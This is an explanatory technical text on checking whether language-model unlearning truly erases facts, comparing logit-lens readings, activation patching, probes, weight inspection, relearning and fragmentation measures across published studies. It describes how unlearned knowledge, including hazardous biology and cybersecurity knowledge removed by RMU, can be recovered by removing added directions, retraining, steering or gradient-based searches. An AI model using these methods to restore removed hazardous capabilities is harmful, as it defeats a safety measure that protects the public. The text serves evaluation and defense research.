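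The amount of displacement varies with the method. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) applied several methods to models that kept suggesting outdated programming functions. NPO and DPO left the hidden states fairly stable but also produced less forgetting. SimNPO, a version of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference, changed them substantially, though in different layers for different models. Lee and colleagues also found a deeper effect for SimNPO than for NPO on TOFU, with patching scores of 0.739 and 0.619 for the settings they selected. A poor lens reading therefore probably needs a second test more after SimNPO than after NPO.

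### What patching can miss

Patching shows what the original model's later layers can do with a state from the unlearned model. The unlearned model's own later layers may no longer be able to use that state. A low erasure score therefore shows that information about the answer has survived, but not that the unlearned model would produce the answer under some other prompt. An evaluator can test the unlearned model's later layers by patching in the other direction, for example by copying the original model's state from layer 20 into the unlearned model. If the unlearned model then produces "Paris", its later layers still work, and the problem is the state they normally receive. If it doesn't, those layers may be suppressing the answer.

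A high erasure score can also be misleading. In the toy, suppose the original model's remaining layers add nothing to the middle state. Patching in the turned state (−0.5, 2) would then leave Paris at rank 4, the same rank the lens gives. Patching corrects only distortions that the original model's later layers can handle, and in a real model they probably couldn't handle a full quarter-turn, because they were never trained on one.

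Anything else that disrupts the later layers also raises the score. If the unlearned model's state is very noisy, the original model may fail to produce the answer even though the state still contains the fact. Because the ratio is capped at 1, the score can't distinguish a state that only lacks the fact from one that does far more damage. Lee and colleagues recommend checking the model's general ability alongside the score.

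One of their results shows why a high score isn't enough to conclude that a model has lost the facts. They suggest 0.77 as the boundary for calling a model erased, since it best separated the two groups of trained models. UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own earlier outputs with the correct token's logit reduced, scored 0.871, above that boundary. But it got only 0.091 on a combined membership inference score, where 1 means the attacks behave as they do on the retain model, which never saw the facts.

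The position of the reading matters for patching as much as for the lens. In one model trained to answer "I don't know", the average score was 0.624 for yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for names, book titles and every other type of answer. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" acts as a negation of "Yes", so training on it changes deeper layers. The positions they read from suggest a simpler explanation. For names and places, they supplied the opening words of the reply before taking a reading. For yes-or-no questions there were no opening words, so they read at the start of the reply, where this training teaches the model to begin a refusal. Testing yes-or-no facts with a few opening words, such as "The correct answer is", would show which explanation is right.

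### The noise that RMU adds

RMU displaces hidden states deliberately. For each forget-set text, it reduces the squared distance between the state at a chosen layer and a fixed target:

‖h(l) − c · u‖²

Here u is a random direction, and c sets how far along it the target lies. Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, assume that training succeeds, so that every forget-set state becomes

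h(l) = c · u + ε

where ε is a small error. Since c · u is the same for every such prompt, the later layers receive nearly the same input whatever the question. The expected logits are then the same too, and only ε can make one question's ranking differ from another's.

Dang and colleagues tested one consequence on 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, using a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. They recorded the highest logit at each step of the replies. These values were lower and less spread out after RMU than in the original model, which fits their account that RMU makes the model's choice of next token less certain. When c was 5 or 10, nearly all the forget-set states pointed almost exactly along u.

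If ε is only random error, the fact is gone from that layer. But ε may also contain what earlier layers added to the residual stream, since a layer that adds a large vector doesn't necessarily remove what was there. In the toy example, the shift by (−2.5, 3) drops both correct answers to 4th but leaves the two states as far apart as before.

Even if the old information stays, it will be hard to detect with the lens. The final normalisation divides the state by its size, so a large vector along u shrinks everything else. The logits then depend mostly on how well each token's unembedding vector lines up with u. If unrelated forget-set questions all have nearly the same top tokens, and the states suddenly become much longer at one layer, the lens output probably reflects the added vector.

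The research note *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* examined a Zephyr model after RMU and found such a jump in length at the start of layer 8, where RMU had applied its loss. From that layer on, the original and unlearned models' states at the last prompt token also pointed in very different directions. The experimenters estimated the direction RMU had added by averaging the difference between the two models' states over a set of prompts. They did this separately for biology and cybersecurity, then stopped the unlearned model from writing anything along either direction.

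The model's replies became coherent again. It also regained most of the accuracy it had lost to RMU on biology questions, and a little under half of what it had lost on cybersecurity questions. This was an informal investigation of one model over a few days, so the exact amounts matter less than the overall result, which was a large but incomplete recovery.

An experiment by Łucki and colleagues is good evidence that the lens can miss retained facts. When they applied the lens to a Zephyr model after RMU, accuracy on biology questions stayed near chance at every layer. But blocking two directions restored much of the lost accuracy without any training on the answers, so much of the information needed for those questions must have survived in the model. Some of the gain may come from restoring the model's ability to handle the question format, but a model that had lost the facts would still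 have had to guess.

The rest may not have returned because some facts were really erased. Another possibility, suggested in the note, is that RMU redirects certain MLP neurons from contributing useful information on these topics to writing the noise. Blocking the noise would not restore their original contribution. The experimenters tried to check this, but the results were inconclusive.

The repair also does damage, because it removes whatever the original states had along the same direction. In the toy example, removing everything along (−2.5, 3) from the shifted Eiffel Tower state gives about (1.43, 1.19). Paris ranks first again, but its logit is only 0.12 above London's, compared with 0.75 before the shift. A correct answer with a narrow lead could lose it this way even if unlearning had left the fact intact. Applying the same removal to the original model would show how much damage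 the repair does.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives a more general explanation of why such changes are easy to reverse. It treats any unlearning loss as a push on the hidden states and works out the directions in which that push is strongest. Standard RMU changes the states mostly along their principal directions, where they already vary most. Directions with less variation change less, so information there may survive unlearning. The analysis also covers gradient ascent and NPO, whose losses apply to the output but reach the hidden states through the layers above.

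RMU can also fail to move the states. With c fixed at 6.5, Dang and colleagues found that it worked at layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr but not at later ones. States in later layers were already longer than the target vector, and training left their length unchanged. When they made the target's length proportional to the state's, unlearning worked at most layers. A target that was too short may be another reason RMU had no effect at layer 30 of Llama 3.1 in the multilingual experiment. If so, the failure is weak evidence about where the fact is stored.

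The noise also affects attacks that automatically search for a string of tokens to bring an answer back. These searches follow the gradient, which shows how changing each token would alter the output. Dang and colleagues argue that after RMU the gradient is close to zero, because the state stays near c · u whatever tokens the attacker tries. A poor lens reading and a failed search may therefore have the same cause, so an evaluator should not count them as two independent signs of erasure.

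### When the lens is the training target

With RMU, the poor lens reading is a side effect. Other methods train on the reading directly, as Patil and colleagues did with their defences against the lens. *REVS* goes furthest, because it targets the sensitive token's rank.

*REVS* first finds a few MLP neurons that matter for each piece of sensitive information. Each neuron adds a vector to the residual stream when it is active. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding gives every token a score, which determines the sensitive token's rank. *REVS* lowers that token's score, converts the altered scores back into a vector, and replaces the old vector with it. It works through the model layer by layer until the token ranks low enough.

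*REVS* tested this on email addresses and web addresses that models had memorised, and on invented social security numbers that the experimenters had taught them. It removed the information more effectively than competing methods and better resisted extraction attacks, including those that use the lens, while leaving the models' other abilities largely intact. This result is useful to a developer who wants to stop those attacks, but it is much weaker as evidence of erasure, because the attacks rank tokens with the same unembedding that guided the edit. The paper leaves it to later work to check for remaining information with trained probes.

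In the toy example, an edit can meet such a target while keeping the facts. Suppose an optimiser has to push the correct answer down to 4th place for both landmarks. The shift by (−2.5, 3) does this and leaves intact the information that distinguishes the tower from the Colosseum. The target doesn't favour erasure over the shift, so the optimiser can meet it with whichever change is easiest to make.

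Pushing an answer too far down the ranking can even reveal it. A retain model should not rank Paris much below other cities for the Eiffel Tower's location. If the edited model ranks " Rome", " London" and " Berlin" at around 2,000 and " Paris" at 40,000, an attacker who knows that the answer is a city can guess Paris because it ranks so far below the others. The evaluator should therefore look for unusual ranks at both ends of the list. Comparing the correct answer's rank with those of the specification's wrong answers at each layer is enough to find them.

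An edit aimed at the token " Paris" may not affect related words such as " Parisian", " Seine" and " Parigi", so these are worth ranking too. If they rank much higher for the tower than for other landmarks, and a retain model or its substitute shows no such difference, the unlearned model still connects the tower with the city. This check doesn't work for a random number, which has no related words.

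For a model like this, the main test should not depend on the unembedding. Patching only partly meets that requirement. At the last layer it is the same calculation as the lens, so the evaluator should leave that layer out. At earlier layers, the original model's remaining layers may be able to rebuild the answer from information that the edit did not target. A low erasure score there would be strong evidence that the fact had survived, whatever the answer's rank. A high score would not settle whether the fact had been erased, since the edit may have put the information in a form that the original model can't use either.

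## Checking the result with probes, weight inspection and retraining

When the lens ranks the answer low and patching can't recover it, an evaluator can train a new decoder on the hidden states, inspect the weights directly, or retrain the model briefly to see whether the fact comes back. A newer test measures how the hidden states for many questions about one subject are arranged. Each of these tests can find a fact that the lens misses, but can also miss a fact the model still holds.

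### Trained probes

A linear probe takes in the hidden state at one layer and returns a choice from a fixed list, such as basketball, baseball or football. For each option c it learns a vector w(c) and a constant b(c), and it picks the option with the highest score:

s(c) = w(c) · h(l) + b(c)

The logit lens has the same form as a linear probe, apart from the normalisation and the constant, and uses the rows of the unembedding as its vectors. A probe learns its vectors from labelled examples, so it can read a fact stored along a direction to which the unembedding barely responds. This makes a probe useful when the correct answer may rank low only because the lens can't decode the hidden state.

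However, a probe can learn the fact from its own training data. Suppose we train one on an unlearned model's hidden states for 64 athletes, labelled with the sports the model was meant to forget. The states have thousands of dimensions, and a linear classifier with more dimensions than examples can almost always fit even random labels. If the states still encode the athletes' names, the probe can learn which name goes with which sport. Its accuracy on those 64 athletes would then be perfect whether or not the model still held the facts.

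Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, avoided this by training probes on athletes whose sports they had not edited and testing them on the edited athletes. Their dataset pairs each of 1,567 athletes with one of three sports. They fine-tuned Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 of the athletes, then trained a probe on the hidden state after each layer. The probe's training data never includes an edited athlete's true sport, so if the probe predicts that sport more often than chance, the information must come from the hidden state.

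Guo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which weights to edit, to test whether the choice matters. Output tracing selects the components that most affect the model's answer. Fact-lookup editing selects the MLP layers where probe accuracy rises fastest in the original model, which is where the model seems to add the sport to its representation of the athlete. The third method trains all the weights.

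After edits guided by output tracing, probes in the early layers still identified the true sport almost 100% of the time. Peak probe accuracy in those layers was also much higher after training all the weights than after fact-lookup editing. After fact-lookup edits, the probes identified the true sport least often, and identified the false one earlier and more consistently.

Part of this result follows from where the edits were made, because an edit to later layers can't change the states before it, and output tracing mostly changed the components that extract the answer rather than the ones that look it up. The result for training all the weights is more informative, because it could have changed the early layers and largely didn't. The curves average three models with different numbers of layers, so they are only a rough guide to where the fact survives.

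If a model has no information about an athlete's sport, a probe should be right about a third of the time. Accuracy near zero means that the edit replaced the true sport with a false one, not that the model has no information about the athlete. For unlearning without a replacement, the right baseline is the accuracy of a probe trained the same way on a retain model, since a name alone may suggest the answer.

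Small forget sets need particular care. With 16 athletes and three sports, guessing gets nine or more right about 5% of the time at any one layer.

A probe trained on kept facts may fail after RMU for the same reason as the lens, since RMU mainly moves the forget-set states. An evaluator can instead train the probe on part of the forget set and test it on the rest, as Reisizadeh and colleagues did with their decoders. This is safe only if the facts are independent, so that knowing one athlete's sport doesn't reveal another's. An evaluator who suspects displaced states should run both versions.

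Probes also need many facts that share a few answers. Guo and colleagues couldn't use them on CounterFact because its answers are too varied. For the Eiffel Tower, an evaluator could train a probe to sort landmarks into Paris, Rome and London, keeping every landmark in the forget set out of the training data. Random guessing would place the tower correctly one time in three, so the test works only for a forget set with many landmarks.

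An earlier study by Lynch, Guo and colleagues, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), looked for latent knowledge in a model trained to forget Harry Potter. The model represented that knowledge about as well as the original did.

Probe accuracy doesn't show whether the unlearned model holds the same information as before or has picked up some other clue. An audit by Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) approaches this by decomposing information. If Y is the fact, and H_o and H_u are the original and unlearned models' hidden states, the information that the two states together carry about Y splits into four parts:

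I(Y; H_o, H_u) = R + U_o + U_u + S

R is the information that either state provides by itself, so it measures what survived unlearning. U_o is the information that only the original state provides, so it measures what was lost. U_u is the information that only the unlearned state provides, and S is the information available only from the two states together.

In the two-landmark example from the previous section, if the tower and the Colosseum are equally likely, the original state carries one bit about which city is correct. Rotating the states by a quarter-turn keeps them distinct, so R is one bit and U_o is zero. Giving both landmarks the same state makes R zero and U_o one bit. The lens ranks Paris 4th in both cases.

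Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for real hidden states, and an estimate that relies on trained decoders has the same weaknesses as a probe. R also includes anything a retain model could infer, so it needs the same baseline.

### Reading the weights

A hidden state depends on the prompt, so a poor rank may reflect only the wording or the reading position. Weight inspection takes in the model's weights and no prompt at all. It uses the fact that an MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

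m(l) = Σ k(j) · v(j)

The value vectors v(j) are part of the weights, so they are the same for every prompt. The prompt affects only the activations k(j), which set how much of each vector the MLP adds to the residual stream. As in *REVS*, multiplying a value vector by the unembedding, W · v(j), scores every token, so the test returns a ranked list of the tokens the vector promotes.

In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) searched for value vectors that promote a single concept. One such vector in Llama 2 has "Harry", "Hog", "Row" and "wand" among its top tokens. Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B each contain 352,256 value vectors, so they filtered the vectors by average score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top tokens expressed one concept, and reviewed the best by hand. They then added noise to each candidate and kept it only if the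 model's answers about that concept changed while its answers about other concepts stayed similar. This left 105 vectors in Llama 2 and 180 in OLMo.

They applied several unlearning methods and compared each vector's top tokens before and after, using the Jaccard similarity:

J = (tokens in both lists) / (tokens in either list)

The last column of the table gives BLEU, a measure of word overlap, between Llama 2's answers about the concept before and after unlearning.

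| Method | Token similarity, Llama 2 | Token similarity, OLMo | Answer overlap, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.970 | 0.119 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.971 | 0.179 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.959 | 0.186 |
| MEMIT, "dummy" answer | 0.725 | 0.778 | 0.087 |
| MEMIT, maximum entropy | 0.813 | 0.592 | 0.036 |
| Direct damage to the vector | 0.022 | 0.006 | 0.462 |

Hong and colleagues used the top 200 tokens to identify the vectors. For lists of that length, a similarity of 0.98 means that 198 of the 200 tokens stayed the same, while 0.592 means that about 149 did. Gradient ascent, DPO and NPO changed the answers a great deal but barely changed the vectors. Restricting a variant of NPO to the matrices that contain the value vectors made little difference in Llama 2 (similarity 0.983).

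An intact vector doesn't prove that the model can still use it. Fine-tuning changes a huge number of weights by tiny amounts, and some of those changes affect the activations, so a model could stop using a vector that fine-tuning left unchanged.

Hong and colleagues measured these activations for ten concepts in Llama 2. On ordinary questions, the average activation of the concept's vector was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after a form of gradient ascent that also protects other knowledge, and 1.42 after DPO. Two adversarial prompts raised the average to at least 3.07 after gradient ascent and 2.03 after DPO, so some prompts could still activate the vectors. Asking in a language with little training data lowered the activations, perhaps because the model uses other vectors for the same topic in that language.

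The last row of the table shows that changing a vector may not remove the knowledge from the model. Damaging the vector directly replaced nearly all its top tokens, but Llama 2's answers still overlapped substantially with the old ones, so other weights must hold much of the same knowledge. Hong and colleagues also examined only MLPs and chose concepts that have a clear vector. An evaluator may find no vector for the Eiffel Tower, but that would be very weak evidence that the model has lost its knowledge of it.

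A vector that promotes " Eiffel", " Paris" and " Seine" also shows only that the model associates these words, not that it stores the fact that the tower is in Paris. The test shares a weakness with the lens because both use the unembedding. *REVS* edits these same vectors to lower a token's rank, so a clean result after *REVS* would mostly confirm that the edit worked as designed.

### Retraining

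Relearning can reveal a fact even when unlearning has scrambled the hidden states so that no decoder can read it. The method trains a copy of the unlearned model on a small training set and measures how much forgotten material comes back for a given amount of training.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used relearning to sort the outcomes of unlearning. If E is a model's accuracy on some set of texts, they calculate two losses:

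loss after unlearning = E(original) − E(unlearned)

loss after retraining = E(original) − E(retrained)

Forgetting is reversible if the loss on the forget set nearly disappears after retraining. It is catastrophic if unlearning also causes a large loss on the retain set. Unlearning aims for forgetting that is neither reversible nor catastrophic.

Their main experiments used Yi-6B with abstracts of scientific papers and computer code, and Qwen2.5-7B with mathematics problems. They tested variants of gradient ascent and NPO, and training on random labels. In one setting, the model received 100 unlearning requests in a row. The table gives Yi-6B's accuracy after gradient ascent at three learning rates and after retraining on the forget set. The learning rate controls the size of each weight update. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

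| Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, retrained | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

All three models had lost most of their accuracy, and a test of their answers would have shown little difference between the second and third. Retraining fully restored the first two. It failed on the third, but that isn't evidence of successful erasure, because the model had lost everything else as well. A retain model would have learned the material easily.

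Xu and colleagues also varied how much text they used for retraining, measured as a percentage of the forget set's size. They started from a Yi-6B model that scored 0% on the forget set after 100 unlearning requests with gradient ascent.

| Amount of text | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
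| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Only retraining recovered the forgotten texts from a model unlearned with these settings. Rewording the inputs, adding a jailbreak prefix, supplying five examples from the forget set and compressing the weights to 4 bits all left accuracy at 0.03% or less. An evaluator who used only these tests would have found no trace of the texts.

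Training on unrelated text may have restored accuracy on the forgotten texts because they were still in the model, or because any ordinary text can repair the general ability that unlearning had also wrecked. A competent model can predict many words of an abstract it has never read. If the accuracy counts correctly predicted tokens, as seems likely, much of the 65.7% could come from general ability. The tables have no retain model, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

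### How fast a retain model learns the same fact

A fair relearning test gives the unlearned model and a retain model the same training data in the same order, with the same learning rate. If n_u and n_r are the numbers of training steps after which each model ranks the answer first, the saving is

saving = 1 − n_u / n_r

Suppose the unlearned model ranks "Paris" first after 5 training steps. If the retain model needs 50, the saving is 90%, which is good evidence that the unlearned model kept something. If the retain model also needs 5, the saving is zero and the fast return is not evidence of retained knowledge. Short, common answers to simple questions may well be this easy to learn. Lee and colleagues' unlearned TOFU models, however, showed a clear saving.

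Slow relearning also needs a control, because a damaged model learns everything slowly. The evaluator can teach both models some newly invented facts. If the unlearned model is also slow to learn those, damage may be why it relearns "Paris" slowly.

Guo and colleagues used a design that depends less on a retain model. They retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then tested it on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the other half's sports after edits guided by output tracing, compared with about 20% after fact-lookup edits. The model can't have reached the higher figure by learning those facts afresh, because the training contained no answers to the test questions.

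If these figures are plain accuracies, guessing among three sports would give about 33%, so 63% would be well above chance. The 20% would be below chance, so it would be no evidence that the knowledge survived, and would probably mean that many of the false sports were still in place.

The retraining test also requires facts that are independent of each other. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball player to golf. Retraining on half the players could teach the model that these people all play basketball, and it would then answer correctly for the other half even if it had kept none of the original facts. They therefore don't count relearning as a valid test in that experiment. A forget set made up of landmarks in Paris would have the same problem.

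Xu and colleagues came closest to the ideal outcome with a method that applies gradient ascent only to the most influential weights. In one run, accuracy fell to 27.8% on the forget set and 51.4% on the retain set, and retraining on unrelated text raised accuracy to only 31.5% and 53.5%. They call this forgetting seemingly irreversible. But in these runs they retrained only on retain-set or unrelated text, and in their main experiments a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance. Accuracy on the retain set also fell by 14 points, so the unlearning affected material the model was meant to keep.

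### The geometry of hidden states

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so a way to predict its result would be useful. Xu and colleagues propose measuring how far unlearning has moved the hidden states. At each layer, they find the two directions along which the original model's states vary most and measure how far the average state moves in that plane after unlearning. They then average this distance over layers. For Yi-6B with gradient ascent, distances of about 10 coincided with full recovery after retraining, and distances above 100 with almost none.

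No single threshold works across models. A Qwen3 14B model moved by 40 and recovered from 48% to 77% on the forget set. A Llama 3 8B model moved by 34 and recovered only from 0.0% to 0.2%. The measure is useful for comparing versions of one model, and it requires the original model for reference.

Peleg and colleagues developed a test that needs only the unlearned model. It takes in several dozen questions about a subject, together with copies in which a neutral name replaces the real one. For each question q(i) and its anonymous copy a(i), they subtract one hidden state from the other:

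Δv(i) = h(q(i)) − h(a(i))

The subtraction should cancel the wording the two versions share and leave whatever the model associates with the name. The idea is that the differences should point in similar directions if the model has knowledge of the subject and scatter if it doesn't. Peleg and colleagues call this scattering fragmentation.

One of their measures divides the questions into ten batches, averages the differences within each batch, and scales each average to length 1. If c is the mean cosine similarity between these directions, the mean squared distance between them is

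D = 2 − 2c

D is 0 when all ten point the same way and 2 when their mean similarity is zero. Because the test returns only this number for each subject and layer, it can suggest whether an unlearned model still treats the Eiffel Tower as familiar, but it can't show whether the model holds the fact that the tower is in Paris.

Across ten chat models, D was on average 1.2 higher for 100 questions about TOFU's invented authors than for 96 questions about Harry Potter, and it was higher in every model. But TOFU has 20 questions per author, so 100 questions must cover at least five authors. Different names could scatter the directions even if the model knew every author, so the difference in D may partly come from the choice of questions.

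Peleg and colleagues then tested whether fragmentation predicts recovery after unlearning. They applied gradient ascent, DPO, NPO, NPO with an added penalty, and RMU to three models, with Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare as the subjects to unlearn. Across 44 or 45 unlearned models, they compared fragmentation with the success of four recovery methods.

| Recovery method | Measure of scatter | Rank correlation with recovery |
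|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | D | −0.51 |
| Automatic search for added text | Entropy of the plain hidden states | +0.45 |
| Steering the hidden states | Entropy of the differences | +0.48 |
| Membership inference | None significant | n/a |

A correlation of 0.5 means fragmentation accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the models' ranking. Examples in the prompt recovered almost nothing from any model on average, so the first correlation is based on a ranking of small differences.

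A bigger difficulty is that the sign of the correlation depends on the recovery method. More scatter went with less recovery through examples in the prompt, but with more recovery through search and steering. Peleg and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that examples in a prompt work only if the model still has one coherent direction for the subject, while search and steering have more directions to use when the states are scattered.

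The results by layer complicate this explanation. Across 11 models with complete data, two measures of scatter near the end of the network correlated negatively with the success of the search (−0.85 and −0.83). The sign of the correlation seems to depend on the measure and the layer as well as the recovery method. An evaluator can't interpret a fragmentation score as "safer" or "less safe" without knowing which kind of recovery it is supposed to predict.

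### Where the tests disagree

Probe and retraining results differ most for RMU. Jang and colleagues found nothing meaningful with probes after RMU. When Xu and colleagues applied RMU to their abstracts and code, accuracy on the forget set in one setting fell to 22.1%, then rose to 78.5% after retraining. The two studies used different models and texts, and some of the rise is new learning. The results are compatible, though, because RMU may shift the hidden states too far for a probe to read while leaving the earlier weights mostly intact.

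In weight inspection, MEMIT looks more thorough than fine-tuning because it changes more of each vector's top tokens, but well over half of the top tokens still survive. Patil and colleagues also recovered 67% of CounterFact answers from GPT-J's hidden states after the "dummy" version of MEMIT.

Retraining can also miss a difference that simpler tests detect. On CounterFact, Guo and colleagues found that retraining on half the edited facts restored none of the rest, whichever weights they had edited. But on multiple-choice questions, models edited in the fact-lookup layers gave the original answer least often.

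When tests conflict, a positive result that a retain model doesn't reproduce should usually count for more than a negative one, since a properly controlled test can't find information that isn't there. Several negative results may share a cause. For example, the lens and the weight test both rely on the unembedding, while patching and a probe trained on kept facts both fail if unlearning has changed the forget-set states into an unfamiliar form. An evaluator with two negative results should therefore choose a third test that wouldn't fail for the same reason.

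The checks below start with those that need the least extra work after a rank test, when some of the hidden states are already saved. Fragmentation comes early because it needs little work, and an evaluator checking only one fact can skip it.

| Order | Test | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probe | Hidden states for many similar facts, ideally from a retain model too | One run per prompt and a short fit per layer |
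| 2 | Fragmentation | Hidden states for dozens of questions about one subject | Two runs per question |
| 3 | Weight inspection | All weights of the original and unlearned models | Little computing, but much searching and checking by hand |
| 4 | Activation patching | Both models, and a retain model for the scale | One run per layer and fact |
| 5 | Retraining | Permission to fine-tune a copy, and a retain model | Several training runs |

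An evaluator can stop as soon as one test with proper controls finds the fact. If a company offers fine-tuning as a service but keeps the weights and hidden states private, retraining is the only one of the five tests that an outsider can run.
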